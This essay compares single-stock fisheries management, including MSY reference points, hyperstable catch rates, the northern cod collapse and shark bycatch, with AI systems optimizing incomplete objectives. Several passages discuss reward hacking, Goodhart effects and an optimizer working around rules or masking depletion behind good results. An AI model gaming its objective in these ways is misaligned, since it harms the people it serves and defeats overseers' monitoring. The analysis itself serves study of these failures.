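# Single-species fisheries management and what it teaches about optimizing an incomplete objective

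## Fish stocks, catch limits and incomplete objectives

Fisheries management means deciding how many fish people may take from the sea, and where, when and with what gear. For several decades after the Second World War, governments mostly did this one stock at a time. A stock is a population of one fish species that scientists assess and managers regulate as a unit. The goal for each stock was its maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that a fleet can in theory take from it year after year. Managers mostly left other species, the seabed and the food web out of the calculation, and fishing did them considerable damage. Ecosystem-based fisheries management, which developed in response, sets fishing rules that also take account of other species, habitats and the food web.

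People who build AI systems have a similar problem, because the measurable quantity they give a system to increase leaves out much of what they care about. Fisheries managers have tried remedies on real ecosystems for decades, with mixed results. The question is which of those remedies would still work if an AI system were doing the optimizing instead of a fishing fleet.

### A management year

Alaska pollock, for example, is the top commercial fish in the United States by volume. In summer, research vessels sample the eastern Bering Sea with nets and echo sounders. Scientists then use the results in a stock assessment, a mathematical model of the population. *Population Assessments*, a guide from NOAA Fisheries, the US federal fisheries agency, lists catch, abundance and biology as the kinds of data commonly used in these assessments.

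The model's two most important estimates are the stock's biomass, or total weight, and its fishing mortality (F), the yearly rate at which fishing removes fish. Managers compare both with reference points. Without fishing, a stock would settle at its unfished biomass (K). The biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield, B_MSY, is well below K, and the corresponding fishing mortality is F_MSY. A reference point can be a target, which managers aim for, or a limit, which they try never to cross. NOAA Fisheries uses reference points to determine whether a stock is overfished (too few fish remain) and whether overfishing is occurring (the fleet is removing fish too fast). A stock can be in either condition without the other.

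The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, one of eight regional councils that work with the agency, then uses the assessment to set a catch limit in tonnes. Managers often use a harvest control rule for much of this step. The rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that converts an estimate of the stock into a catch limit. Scientists recommend an overfishing limit and an "acceptable biological catch" at or below it. The council then chooses a total allowable catch, which may not exceed the acceptable biological catch.

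The 2025 assessment reports were incomplete when the council met to set the 2026 limits, so it used the previous year's (Rosen, *Without completed 2025 reports, federal fishery managers use last year's data*, 2025). It recommended 1.375 million tonnes of Bering Sea pollock, the same as for 2025 (KUCB, *Federal fisheries managers hold Bering Sea pollock catch steady*, 2025). National Fisherman put the drop in pollock biomass at 30% and quoted the council's executive director, Diana Evans, on why the limit barely changed. Her understanding was that the council's scientific committee saw no need for an extra buffer because one already existed. She also pointed to a cap on the combined catch of all Bering Sea groundfish (fish that live on or near the bottom). The NMFS rule for 2025 and 2026 requires the limits for all target groundfish to add up to between 1.4 and 2.0 million tonnes. They add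 up to 2.0 million in both years, so the cap does constrain them.

By October 3, 2026, the sectors of the Bering Sea pollock fleet had caught between 85% and 99% of their shares, according to Alaska News' *Bering Sea pollock fleet nears its 2026 limits* (2026). By autumn, a new survey pointed to the fewest Pacific cod in the same waters since 1989. Federal scientists recommended cutting the 2027 cod limit by 12.5%, to 123,787 tonnes, as Alaska News' *Scientists call for lower Bering Sea cod limit* (2026) reported. The recommended limit went down because the number of fish went down, as the system's designers intended.

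### What counts as success

Two numbers determine whether a stock passes or fails: how hard the fleet has recently fished it, relative to its overfishing level, and how abundant it is, relative to its target. NOAA (2025) plots each stock as a point, with fishing on the vertical axis and abundance on the horizontal axis. Many points fall in the good region, with fishing somewhat below the overfishing level and abundance somewhat above the target. US law has required annual catch limits in all fisheries since 2011, according to a primer from the think tank Center for American Progress (2012). These limits are meant to keep stocks in that region or bring them back to it.

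By this standard the method has done well. Catch limits for single species have let many stocks recover from overfishing, as Hakai Magazine notes in an article that otherwise argues for a broader approach. NOAA Fisheries' *North Pacific Fishery Management* (2026) sums up the Alaskan record by saying that science and adaptive management "sustain high fishery yields".

But the chart has no axis for anything else, including bycatch, the animals that fishers catch unintentionally. In 2025 the boats fishing for pollock also caught 19,773 Chinook salmon and 151,334 other salmon, according to agency figures cited by Alaska News. How much this matters to the rivers of western Alaska is disputed. Observers count these fish, and the annual rule includes limits for some bycatch species, so Alaska is well past pure single-species management. Still, the number of salmon killed doesn't affect the pollock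 stock's position on the chart. Other effects are missing from both the pollock assessment's two headline numbers and the catch report, such as what the nets did to the seabed and whether enough pollock remained within reach of the fur seals that eat it.

Managers do care about the wider ecosystem. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Management Philosophy and Policies* sets out a vision of robust populations at every level of the food web, including marine mammals and seabirds. The narrow score comes partly from post-war fisheries management, which took what Sustainable Fisheries UW's *What are the implicit values we're using in fisheries management?* calls a "productionist" view, that people should harvest marine life to the greatest sustainable extent. It also had a practical purpose. Dave Fluharty, a fisheries policy expert at the University of Washington, told Hakai Magazine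 that the science "chose to simplify the questions" and asked, for instance, how many adult fish it takes to maintain a given population of young ones. That question can be answered, and it is much easier to model than "How is the Bering Sea doing?"

### Proxies, rewards and Goodhart's law

AI researchers describe this situation in terms of rewards. In reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2018) describe it as giving the agent the value of every combination of state and action. They compare the designer's difficulty to that of people writing a contract, who can't foresee and specify everything they want from each other. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his food and daughter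 to gold too. The king's faulty wish is an example of reward misspecification. Van Roy uses the term reward hacking for cases where an optimizer follows such a wish and causes bad, unintended consequences.

A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that an optimizer has instructions to increase, in place of everything its principal cares about. The principal is whoever the optimizer is supposed to serve. An unmentioned attribute is something the principal cares about that the proxy objective leaves out. Over-optimization means pushing the proxy so far that the true objective falls. In the Bering Sea the principal is roughly the public, sustained pollock catch is the proxy, and the seabed is an unmentioned attribute. (Fisheries scientists use the word "proxy" too, but for something narrower. Cadrin, in *Unintended Consequences of MSY Proxies for Defining Overfishing and Sustaining Fisheries*,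 is concerned with the substitutes that managers use when they can't estimate F_MSY itself. So a fishery may run on a stand-in for a stand-in.)

The best-known statement about proxies is Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart held that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more exact account. A regulator has a true goal but can act only on a proxy for it, and a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between the two. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen. Its examples are windmills, school tests and cobras, so the fishing parallels below do not come from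 it.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest proxy values also selects for noise. A manager who raises quotas wherever the survey estimate is highest will tend to favour stocks that the survey overcounted. No choice of proxy avoids this entirely.
- Extremal: the relationship held in the range where people observed it and fails outside. A growth model that scientists fitted to an abundant stock may be badly off for a depleted one.
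- Causal: the regulator's own action changes the relationship. Fishing that takes the largest fish can select against fast growth, and then the stock no longer grows as the yield calculation assumed.
- Adversarial: somebody else with different goals does it. If a quota counts only landed fish, a skipper can throw the less valuable ones overboard.

### A wrong measure and a missing one

A measure can be wrong, or it can be right but leave out something that matters. These two failures can look alike at first, but they need different repairs.

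Pacific salmon show how a catch limit can rest on a wrong measure. Salmon return to particular streams to spawn, and the fish of each stream form a subpopulation with its own adaptations, but the subpopulations mix on the fishing grounds. The National Research Council's *Dynamic Changes in Marine Ecosystems* (2006) explains that when a fishery takes them together, a catch that the productive subpopulations can sustain may deplete the weak ones or wipe them out. Managers who treat the mixture as one stock therefore misjudge the stock they are setting the limit for. Better data, such as genetic samples or separate counts for each stream, would make the measure more accurate.

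Capelin, a forage fish (one of the small schooling fish that larger animals eat), illustrate the problem of a missing measure. Cod eat capelin, and different groups of fishers catch the two. Suppose scientists know the capelin stock perfectly and set a catch limit that keeps it safe. The National Research Council points out that protecting cod would still require a lower capelin catch. A better capelin survey wouldn't reveal this, because the capelin estimate was already correct. Somebody has to decide whether food for cod counts, and how much capelin catch to give up for it. The Council says plainly that the second decision is about allocation and that science can't settle it.

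Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme covers both failures. Missing measures fall under their case where the goal depends on several factors and the proxy relates to only some of them. Leaving out a factor does harm when increasing the proxy uses that factor up. This doesn't always happen, and there are theorems about when it does.

Leaving other species out of the objective can make the target for the managed species wrong. Reference points such as B_MSY depend on how many fish die from causes other than fishing, and for many species the main cause is predators. If predator numbers change and managers ignore this, the death rate in the model is out of date and the target is wrong even by single-species standards. So a manager who cares only about yield still has some reason to look at the food web.

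### The turn to ecosystem-based management

Treaties and statutes included the missing measures well before most catch limits did. The 1980 Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, whose drafters worried about krill fishing, committed its members to maintain the ecological relationships between harvested species and the species that depend on them, and to prevent changes, or minimize the risk of changes, that are not potentially reversible over two or three decades. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers stocks that migrate widely or straddle national boundaries at sea, and it extends conservation duties to associated and dependent species. A 1996 amendment to the main US fisheries statute, which dates from 1976, added what the National Research Council describes as a mandate to protect the marine ecosystem. Two years later an expert panel under Fluharty reported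 to Congress on ecosystem-based management. The Reykjavik Declaration on responsible fisheries followed in 2001, and a UN summit in 2002 set 2010 as the date for putting the ecosystem approach into effect. The European Union has had a common fisheries policy since 1970 and added an ecosystem-based approach to its objectives in the 2013 reform. According to the review *Managing fisheries and ecosystems* (2025), steps to carry out the approach came "much later" than the declarations.

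### Earlier comparisons with AI

Very little published work compares fisheries management with AI alignment, and searches of preprint servers and the web found no paper that examines which remedies from one field would work in the other.

AI research usually uses fisheries to test whether agents can share a resource. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, gives a group of language-model agents a common lake. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, five agents fish a lake holding 100 tons of fish for twelve months, and after each harvest the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) recounts that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the shared resource. The others failed mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of their catch.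 *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) is closer to real management because its norms are adapted from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 1995 code of conduct for fisheries. But both simulations track a single fish population and no other species, such as seals, so even perfect management would not show how an agent treats attributes its objective doesn't mention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) has much the same limitation, since it trained a neural network to set quotas for one stock and compared it with the known optimal policy.

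Some AI research comes closer to the ideas used in fisheries management. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should satisfice, meaning they should meet several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. They also propose hard caps on resources such as data-centre energy. Both ideas are familiar in fisheries management, but theirs come from post-growth economics. Pihlakas (2024) built AI safety benchmarks around sustainability, diminishing returns and resource sharing, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested language models for runaway optimization. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that research on populations of AI agents can borrow from the study of evolving ecosystems. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give the broadest treatment in *Dead rats, dopamine,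 performance metrics, and peacock tails*, where they regard proxy failure as an inherent risk in any goal-oriented system. If they are right, comparing fleets with AI systems is at least reasonable, but any claim that a remedy for one would work on the other is for now an inference.

### Four questions for every remedy

A cap on salmon bycatch depends on someone having thought to protect salmon, whereas an area closed to all fishing also protects seabed animals that nobody has listed. Protection that doesn't require naming in advance what could be harmed probably matters more for AI systems than for fishing fleets, because people have a fair idea of what a trawl net can damage and a much poorer one of what a capable AI system might.

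A remedy that works without measurement has a large advantage, even if it is crude. Mentioning the seabed in a law does little if no one surveys it. The National Research Council expects any management that accounts for the food web to need continuous monitoring, which costs money every year.

The remedy may not hold if the optimizer looks for ways around it. Fishers sometimes obey rules in ways that defeat their purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, and are therefore especially critical for AI. A rule that has held up against fishing crews for thirty years has passed a real test, but perhaps a milder one than AI would pose.

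Managers can sometimes notice and undo damage in time. If a survey shows poor results, cod managers can cut the next year's catch, and the stock may recover if it is still productive. But heavy fishing can also push an ecosystem into a different state, and the National Research Council warns that this shift may be irreversible. Slow responses make the damage worse. Bering Sea managers get a new assessment about once a year, and they had to set the 2026 pollock limit from an old one.

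## How the catch target for a single stock is set, and how it can be misjudged

At its unfished biomass, K, a fish stock doesn't grow, because young fish and the growth of older ones only replace the weight lost to deaths. When a fleet thins the stock, the remaining fish have more food and space, and the stock adds more weight each year than it loses. A fleet that catches exactly this surplus leaves the stock the same size. The maximum sustainable yield is the largest such surplus, so to find it, scientists need to know the size at which the stock grows fastest.

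### The Schaefer model

The textbook answer comes from Milner Schaefer, who published it in 1954 in the bulletin of the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission. Schaefer took the logistic curve, which Pierre-François Verhulst had proposed for populations in 1838, and applied it to the weight of a stock. If B is the stock's current biomass, then

yearly growth = rB(1 − B/K)

Here r is the intrinsic growth rate, the yearly rate at which a stock would grow if it were so small that crowding didn't matter. The term in brackets accounts for crowding. It is close to 1 when fish are scarce and falls to zero when B reaches K.

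The curve peaks where its slope, r(1 − 2B/K), is zero. That happens at B = K/2, so B_MSY is half the unfished biomass. Putting K/2 into the formula gives MSY = r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4. In this model the catch is fishing mortality times biomass, so F_MSY is rK/4 divided by K/2, or r/2.

Suppose a stock has r = 0.4 and K = 1,000,000 tonnes. Its B_MSY is 500,000 tonnes, and a fleet can take 100,000 tonnes a year from it at a fishing mortality of 0.2. Other stock sizes support smaller catches:

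| Biomass (tonnes) | Yearly surplus (tonnes) | Fishing mortality that keeps the stock there |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 36,000 | 0.04 |
| 750,000 | 75,000 | 0.10 |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 0.20 |
| 250,000 | 75,000 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 36,000 | 0.36 |

A stock of either 750,000 or 250,000 tonnes can sustain a catch of 75,000 tonnes. Managers therefore can't tell from a steady catch alone whether the stock is above or below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch.

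It also matters a great deal whether managers fix a tonnage or a rate. Suppose they fix the catch at 100,000 tonnes, and a few bad years reduce the stock to 450,000. The surplus is now 99,000 tonnes, so the fleet takes slightly more each year than the stock replaces. If nobody lowers the limit, the stock takes about 25 years to fall to 400,000 tonnes, another 15 to reach 250,000, and five more to disappear. If managers instead hold fishing mortality at 0.2, the catch at 450,000 tonnes is 90,000, which is less than the surplus, and the stock recovers. A fixed rate is much safer, but to turn it into a catch limit, managers must multiply it by an estimate of biomass, and the real rate is 0.2 only if that estimate is right.

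### From a drawing to a legal duty

Maximum sustainable yield was a goal of US policy before anyone had a theory of it. In 1949 Wilbert Chapman, a fisheries official at the State Department, published a bell-shaped curve of sustainable yield against fishing intensity in the department's bulletin. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, describe the curve's political use. The left side represented "inadequate" fishing, supposedly the condition of the tuna off Central and South America that the US fleet wanted to catch. The right side represented "excessive" fishing, supposedly the condition of the Alaska salmon that Japan wanted to catch. Chapman never gave a reason for the bell shape. International negotiators adopted the idea anyway, and under the treaty that followed in 1955, a country that wanted to keep foreign boats out first had to prove that its fish were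 overfished.

Schaefer's model supplied the missing theory five years after the drawing. Textbook authors adopted it quickly. Pauly and Froese think this was probably because one short equation covered mortality, growth and reproduction. Governments wrote MSY into the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, and the European Union made it the overarching objective of its fisheries policy in 2013.

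By then the fisheries scientist Peter Larkin had already published "An epitaph for the concept of maximum sustained yield" (1977), which raised several objections to MSY. One was that nobody knows r or K exactly, so managers who aim for the top of the curve will sometimes overshoot it. Another was that some parts of a stock are more productive than others, as with salmon from different streams. Larkin also objected that MSY accounts only for the species the fleet is trying to catch.

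The remaining two objections were about money and politics. MSY accounts for the benefits of fishing but not the costs. The last few tonnes before the peak take a lot of extra fuel and labour, so the most profitable catch is usually somewhat below the maximum. The target is also sensitive to political pressure. A minister who hears that 100,000 tonnes is the largest safe catch will find it hard to allow the industry only 80,000.

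Uncertainty and uneven productivity make the catch target wrong, and the target also leaves out other species and the cost of fishing. None of these problems is an argument against sustainability.

### A limit, a target or a mistake

Pauly and Froese reply that the original concept of MSY is sound but people abused it. They once thought it too simple themselves, but changed their minds after fitting Schaefer's model to hundreds of stocks with newer statistical methods.

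One abuse that Pauly and Froese describe is a change to the equation. In 1969 Pella and Tomlinson added a parameter that moves the peak of the curve. With a low enough value, the maximum yield comes at about 12% of unfished biomass (K), so a badly depleted stock appears to be on target. Agencies in several major countries went on to set B_MSY, the biomass that gives the maximum yield, at 30–40% of K, which Pauly and Froese consider too low. This part of their case is contested. Many modern models that track fish by age also put the peak well below half of K, although Pauly and Froese blame that on fleets that catch too many young fish.

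Their example of orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish, is harder to dispute. Separate populations live on different underwater mountains, and thinning the fish on one mountain does nothing for growth on another. Managers nevertheless calculated a single MSY for all the populations combined, and many spawning groups collapsed.

Pauly and Froese would keep MSY as a limit. If managers aim for B_MSY and hit it on average, the stock will be below it half the time, so the target has to be higher. Pauly and Froese suggest about 60% of K. This loses little catch because the yield curve is nearly flat around its top.

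Recent simulations suggest that some official values of F_MSY are too high to meet the safety rule that applies to them. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which gives scientific advice on Northeast Atlantic fisheries, requires that fishing at F_MSY carry at most a 5% chance of pushing the spawning stock below its limit. Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, retested four stocks with simulations that included the delay between collecting data and setting the catch. For three of them, fishing at the ICES value carried a risk above 5%. Four stocks is a small sample, but around three quarters of the region's data-rich stocks have relied on the same software. Winker and colleagues also want F_MSY to become an upper limit.

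Other critics would drop MSY altogether. Current Affairs' *'Sustainable Fishing' is a Lie* calls it pseudoscience and objects to any policy that aims to halve wild populations. The essay cites the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which declared in 1975 that MSY and other single-species concepts "are not adequate as a basis for management of wild living resources". It also quotes Sidney Holt, one of the founders of fisheries science, who wrote that MSY "enthrones and institutionalizes greed". Pauly and Froese, who corresponded with Holt, agree that he loathed it, but add that he relented near the end of his life and in 2015 proposed to the European Commission a version with fishing pressure well below the MSY level.

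The essay is right that Schaefer's optimum halves a stock by design. Its claim that MSY-based management has failed to bring stocks back is too sweeping, since some have recovered. But its main objection is about values. Someone who regards fish as wildlife rather than a crop has no reason to accept the target, even if scientists estimate r and K perfectly. Turning MSY from a target into a limit only partly answers that objection.

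### When catch rates hide a decline

All these proposals assume that managers know roughly how many fish there are. Research surveys are expensive, so scientists have often relied on the fleet's catch rate, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. If boats catch half as much per hour, it seems reasonable to conclude that half as many fish are left.

Catch rates often don't track the size of a stock. Many fish gather in schools, and skippers go where the schools are. As the stock shrinks, the survivors may bunch together in the best places, where boats can still fill their nets. Better sonar and stronger engines also raise catch rates. Fisheries scientists use the term hyperstability for catch rates that stay high while the stock declines.

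The catch rate can be modeled as proportional to the stock's biomass, B, raised to some power. With a power of 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. With a power of 0.3, a strong case of hyperstability, a stock can lose half its fish while the catch rate drops by only 19%. If the stock loses 90%, the catch rate is still about half of what it was, because 0.1 to the power 0.3 is about 0.5.

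This can ruin the stock in the worked example. Suppose heavy fishing has reduced it from 1,000,000 tonnes to 100,000, and managers estimate the stock from the catch rate alone. The rate has halved, so they conclude that 500,000 tonnes remain, which is B_MSY. They apply the correct F_MSY of 0.2 and set a limit of 100,000 tonnes, which is the entire remaining stock.

Catch rates measure how well the fleet is doing, so they become a poorer guide to the stock as skippers get better at finding fish. People who monitor an AI system mainly through its results would presumably face a similar difficulty, because a capable system could keep producing good results for a long time while using up whatever those results depended on.

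### Canada's northern cod

The best-known collapse of this kind was that of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. The cod once supported one of the world's largest fisheries, and catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The stock shrank until the late 1970s, partly recovered in the 1980s, and crashed in the early 1990s. The government closed the main fishery in 1992, and the spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995.

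Fisheries scientists usually name hyperstability as a major cause. During the 1980s, offshore trawlers kept finding dense concentrations of cod, so their catch rates stayed high. Assessments that relied on those rates overestimated the stock. The government then set catch limits that looked moderate but allowed a much larger share of the fish to be caught than it intended. Inshore fishers, who depended on cod coming to the coast, had complained for years that there were fewer fish.

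Fishing was only one of the causes. The current assessment puts fishing mortality above natural mortality for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. But natural mortality then rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94, a rate at which about 8% of fish survive a year. The water was extremely cold, and the stock of capelin, which cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada associates the collapse of the wider ecosystem with both the cold and overfishing.

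Even so, northern cod is a poor example of harm to something the objective left out, because the stock that collapsed was the one managers were trying to sustain. A manager who cared only about cod landings would have wanted much lower limits in the 1980s, and a more accurate count would have been a reason to set them. The capelin complicate this, since a manager who watched the cod's food supply might have had more warning. Losing the cod affected other species too, but that was a result of the collapse.

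The recovery has taken more than thirty years. Fishing mortality has been below 0.05 since 2004, yet the stock barely grew between 2016 and 2024. It then increased, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. That is roughly nine tenths of B_MSY. Canada's "Healthy Zone" begins at eight tenths of B_MSY, and the assessment gives the stock a 70% chance of being above that line. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* (2026) reports that the quota rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024, when the commercial fishery reopened, to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

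Scientists have revised B_MSY downward, partly because the stock itself has changed, and the zones have moved down with it. According to the assessment, the stock's apparent status has therefore improved by more than the growth in biomass alone would justify. Scientists also left out tagging data from 2020 onwards because they conflicted with the surveys and catch records and made the model unstable. They still don't know why fishers are returning so few tags.

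Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, remains concerned about the latest increase, and the official projections partly support that concern. In the assessment, the stock has a 21% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026 with no fishing, and a 44% chance with removals of about 64,000 tonnes a year, the modelled figure closest to the new quota. The risk of falling back below the limit by 2029 is much lower, at 5%.

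Other Canadian cod have not recovered. In the waters off southwestern Nova Scotia, the 2025 spawning stock was 2,666 tonnes, or 24% of its limit, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026).

### How far off assessments are

Large errors also occur beyond the cod assessments of the 1980s. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) checked old assessments against newer ones. Each new assessment re-estimates the stock's whole history, including the final year of any older assessment. The team gathered 986 assessments of 230 stocks and compared 756 of the older final-year estimates with the latest estimates for the same years. They measured each stock against its largest size on record, which they used as a substitute for K.

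Older assessments were too optimistic for 152 of the 230 stocks. The average overestimate across all 230 was 11.5%, which a cautious manager could allow for, but 8.5% of the assessments gave more than double the later figure. In the worked example, managers who consistently believe there are twice as many fish as there are will allow a fishing mortality of 0.4 when they intend 0.2. A mortality of 0.4 equals r, so the stock declines towards zero.

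Edgar and colleagues also found what they call phantom recoveries. For overfished stocks, estimates were inflated mostly in the final year of an assessment, the year on which managers act. A stock that was really flat therefore seemed to be growing, and the growth disappeared from later assessments. Managers would misjudge both how many fish there were and whether their rules were working. If the same bias still holds, 24 of the 230 stocks have fallen below a tenth of their record size, compared with 13 in current assessments.

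The paper's suggested causes include scarce data for low-value stocks, warming seas and pressure to choose the most optimistic scenario. A complex assessment can have more than 40 parameters and settings, and scientists may adjust them until the result matches what they expected. One proposed remedy is a "red team", an independent group encouraged to explore pessimistic scenarios. Another is to compare fished waters with marine reserves, where changes in the fish can't be due to fishing.

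Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, backed the findings, but Steven Cadrin, who has worked on stock assessments for decades, called them "invalid" in a news report excerpted by Saving Seafood (2024), partly because the newest assessment may be just as wrong as the older ones. This is a serious objection to the comparison between healthy and overfished stocks, because Edgar and colleagues sorted stocks into those groups by their latest estimates. If a latest estimate is too low by chance, the stock is more likely to land in the overfished group, and its older estimates will look too high by comparison. Noise alone would therefore produce some of the pattern. It wouldn't explain why older assessments were too high for two thirds of all the stocks, because that count involves no sorting.

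In the same news report, Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington raised the more practical objection that many managers already look back at past errors and correct for them. But in testimony for a sport-fishing association, Hilborn (2023), in *Ray Hilborn presentation*, told a US fishery council that Pacific halibut have perhaps the best data in the world, and that even so, halibut scientists had twice in 35 years found their assessments badly wrong, by "perhaps a factor of 2". Both sides therefore accept that large errors happen even with good data, but they disagree about how often the errors are optimistic.

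### The state of the world's stocks

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classed 62.4% of marine stocks as biologically sustainable in its 2026 report, according to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026), which certifies fisheries. The other 37.6% were overfished. Larger stocks do better, and sustainable stocks supplied 72.6% of landings. The previous year's review of 2,570 stocks put the overfished share at 35.5% (Global Seafood Alliance, *FAO’s most detailed fishery review shows positive trends and regional gaps*, 2025). The FAO has been expanding its list of stocks, so part of the increase may come from counting different ones. The "sustainable" label is fairly lenient, since it includes stocks down to about 40% of their unfished size, somewhat below Schaefer's optimum.

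The world's wild catch was about 92 million tonnes in 2024 and has stayed between 86 and 94 million since the late 1980s, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026). The FAO attributes this stability to ecological limits and to effective management of some stocks. But a steady catch, whether worldwide or from a single stock, can occur with very different numbers of fish in the water.

The strongest evidence that single-stock management can rebuild stocks comes from a 2020 study by Hilborn and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that scientifically assessed stocks, which provide about half of the reported world catch, were increasing on average. In regions with less developed management, fishing pressure was much higher and fish were scarcer. Critics replied in the same journal a year later that the upward trend depends on how one averages the stocks.

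Edgar and colleagues' data are more encouraging than their paper's title suggests. In 1980, the average stock was at 50% of its record size, according to the latest assessments. It fell to 35% by 2006, then rose to 47% by 2017. The researchers stress that stocks in their overfished group stayed low, but this is partly true by definition, because a stock that had recovered by its latest assessment would not be in the group. The average stock's recovery therefore looks real, though smaller and less certain than official figures suggested at the time.

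Comparisons between regions can't prove that management caused the difference, since countries that assess their fish also tend to be rich and to have valuable stocks. Tuna are both valuable and managed by international bodies, and just over 91% of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable (Wyke, 2026, *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*). In an interview for Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, named insufficient management as the biggest problem. Hilborn estimates that about half of the world's fish stocks are not assessed.

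## Damage done by fishing gear to other species and the seabed

A fleet can keep its target stock at the level managers want and still wipe out another species through bycatch. When the same gear takes several species at once, known as a joint catch, managers choose a fishing mortality that suits the target species, but fishing at that rate also kills other species the gear can catch.

### Why slow-growing species disappear

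The stock in the earlier worked example has r = 0.4, and the fleet fishes it at its optimum, F = 0.2. Suppose a second species lives on the same grounds and also follows Schaefer's equation, but matures late and has few young, so its r is 0.1. Its fishing mortality is a fraction c of the target's. This fraction is 1 if the gear catches both species equally easily, and close to 0 if the second species mostly lives elsewhere or slips through the mesh.

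Each year the second species grows by rB(1 − B/K), and the fleet removes cF × B. Its numbers settle where the two are equal. Dividing both by B gives

r(1 − B/K) = cF, so B/K = 1 − cF/r

For the target, c is 1 and the formula gives 1 − 0.2/0.4, or half the unfished biomass, which is B_MSY. For the slow species it gives 1 − 2c:

| Fraction c | Fishing mortality on the slow species | Where the slow species settles |
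|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 80% of unfished |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 50% of unfished |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 20% of unfished |
| 0.50 or more | 0.10 or more | dies out |

In every row, the target stock stays at B_MSY, yields its full 100,000 tonnes a year and passes both tests that managers apply.

The loss can also be slow. With c at exactly 0.5, a quarter of the slow species is left after 30 years and a tenth after 90. With c at 1, it falls below a tenth in about 17 years. The formula treats c as constant, but in real populations it changes as animals move and as fleets change their gear or grounds. The formula still shows that what matters is the fishing mortality a species faces relative to how fast its population can grow.

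The model also suggests two ways to help the other species. Managers can reduce F, though beyond some point this substantially reduces the target catch. Or the fleet can reduce c by fishing at a different depth or with different hooks. In the model, cutting c from 0.5 to 0.25 allows the species to stabilize at half its unfished level instead of going extinct, with no loss of target catch. In practice, reducing c usually has some drawback.

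### Oceanic whitetip sharks and tuna

In the western and central Pacific, longline boats fish for tuna with long lines of baited hooks. Oceanic whitetip sharks swim near the surface and go for the bait. Their population there has fallen by about 95%, mostly because of accidental catch, according to Mongabay's *Whitetip sharks declared critically endangered but gain no protections in Pacific* (2019). Neubauer and Large (2025), in *Stock Assessment of Oceanic Whitetip Shark in the Western and Central Pacific Ocean*, note that few, if any, fisheries target the species and that longlines affect it most.

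Tuna are doing better than the whitetip shark. Pita Ligaiula, reporting on a scientific presentation to the region's fisheries commission, puts the spawning biomass of bigeye tuna at 35% of what it would be without fishing. Neither bigeye nor South Pacific albacore is overfished or undergoing overfishing. The same presentation described the whitetip as "severely depleted", although its population had risen slightly from 4% of its unfished level.

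Crews may no longer keep oceanic whitetip sharks. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) now lists the species as overfished but not undergoing overfishing, whereas an earlier assessment found that it was both. Recovery will probably still take decades. A species with an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 0.1 per year would need about 32 years to grow from 4% to half of its unfished level, even if none were caught.

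The same contrast appears across the open ocean. *Seventy years of tunas, billfishes, and sharks as sentinels of global ocean health* (Juan-Jordá, Murua and colleagues, 2022) tracks an index of extinction risk. The risk to tunas and billfishes rose for about 58 years until effective management reversed the trend, while the risk to sharks, which the same fisheries harm, is still rising. Down To Earth's *UNOC3* reports that the FAO's 2025 review found 43.5% of 23 migratory shark stocks unsustainably fished. Tuna boats often catch these sharks by accident. These broad findings are weaker evidence than the whitetip case, because some fleets catch sharks on purpose and governments generally manage sharks less closely.

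### Discards

Fishers throw much of their unwanted catch back into the sea, often dead. *Benchmarking global fisheries discards* (Gilman, Perez Roda and colleagues, 2020) presents the FAO's third global estimate of these discards, which is 9.1 million tonnes a year for 2010–2014 (95% interval 6.7 to 16.1 million), or 10.8% of the world catch. Shrimp trawlers discard 55% of what they catch, and trawlers of all kinds account for almost 60% of all discards.

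The interval is wide because few fleets carry observers. Measured discard rates were available for fisheries that together land only a fifth of the retained catch. For the rest, the researchers used estimated rates for particular countries or worldwide averages for each type of gear. They did not include unreported catch.

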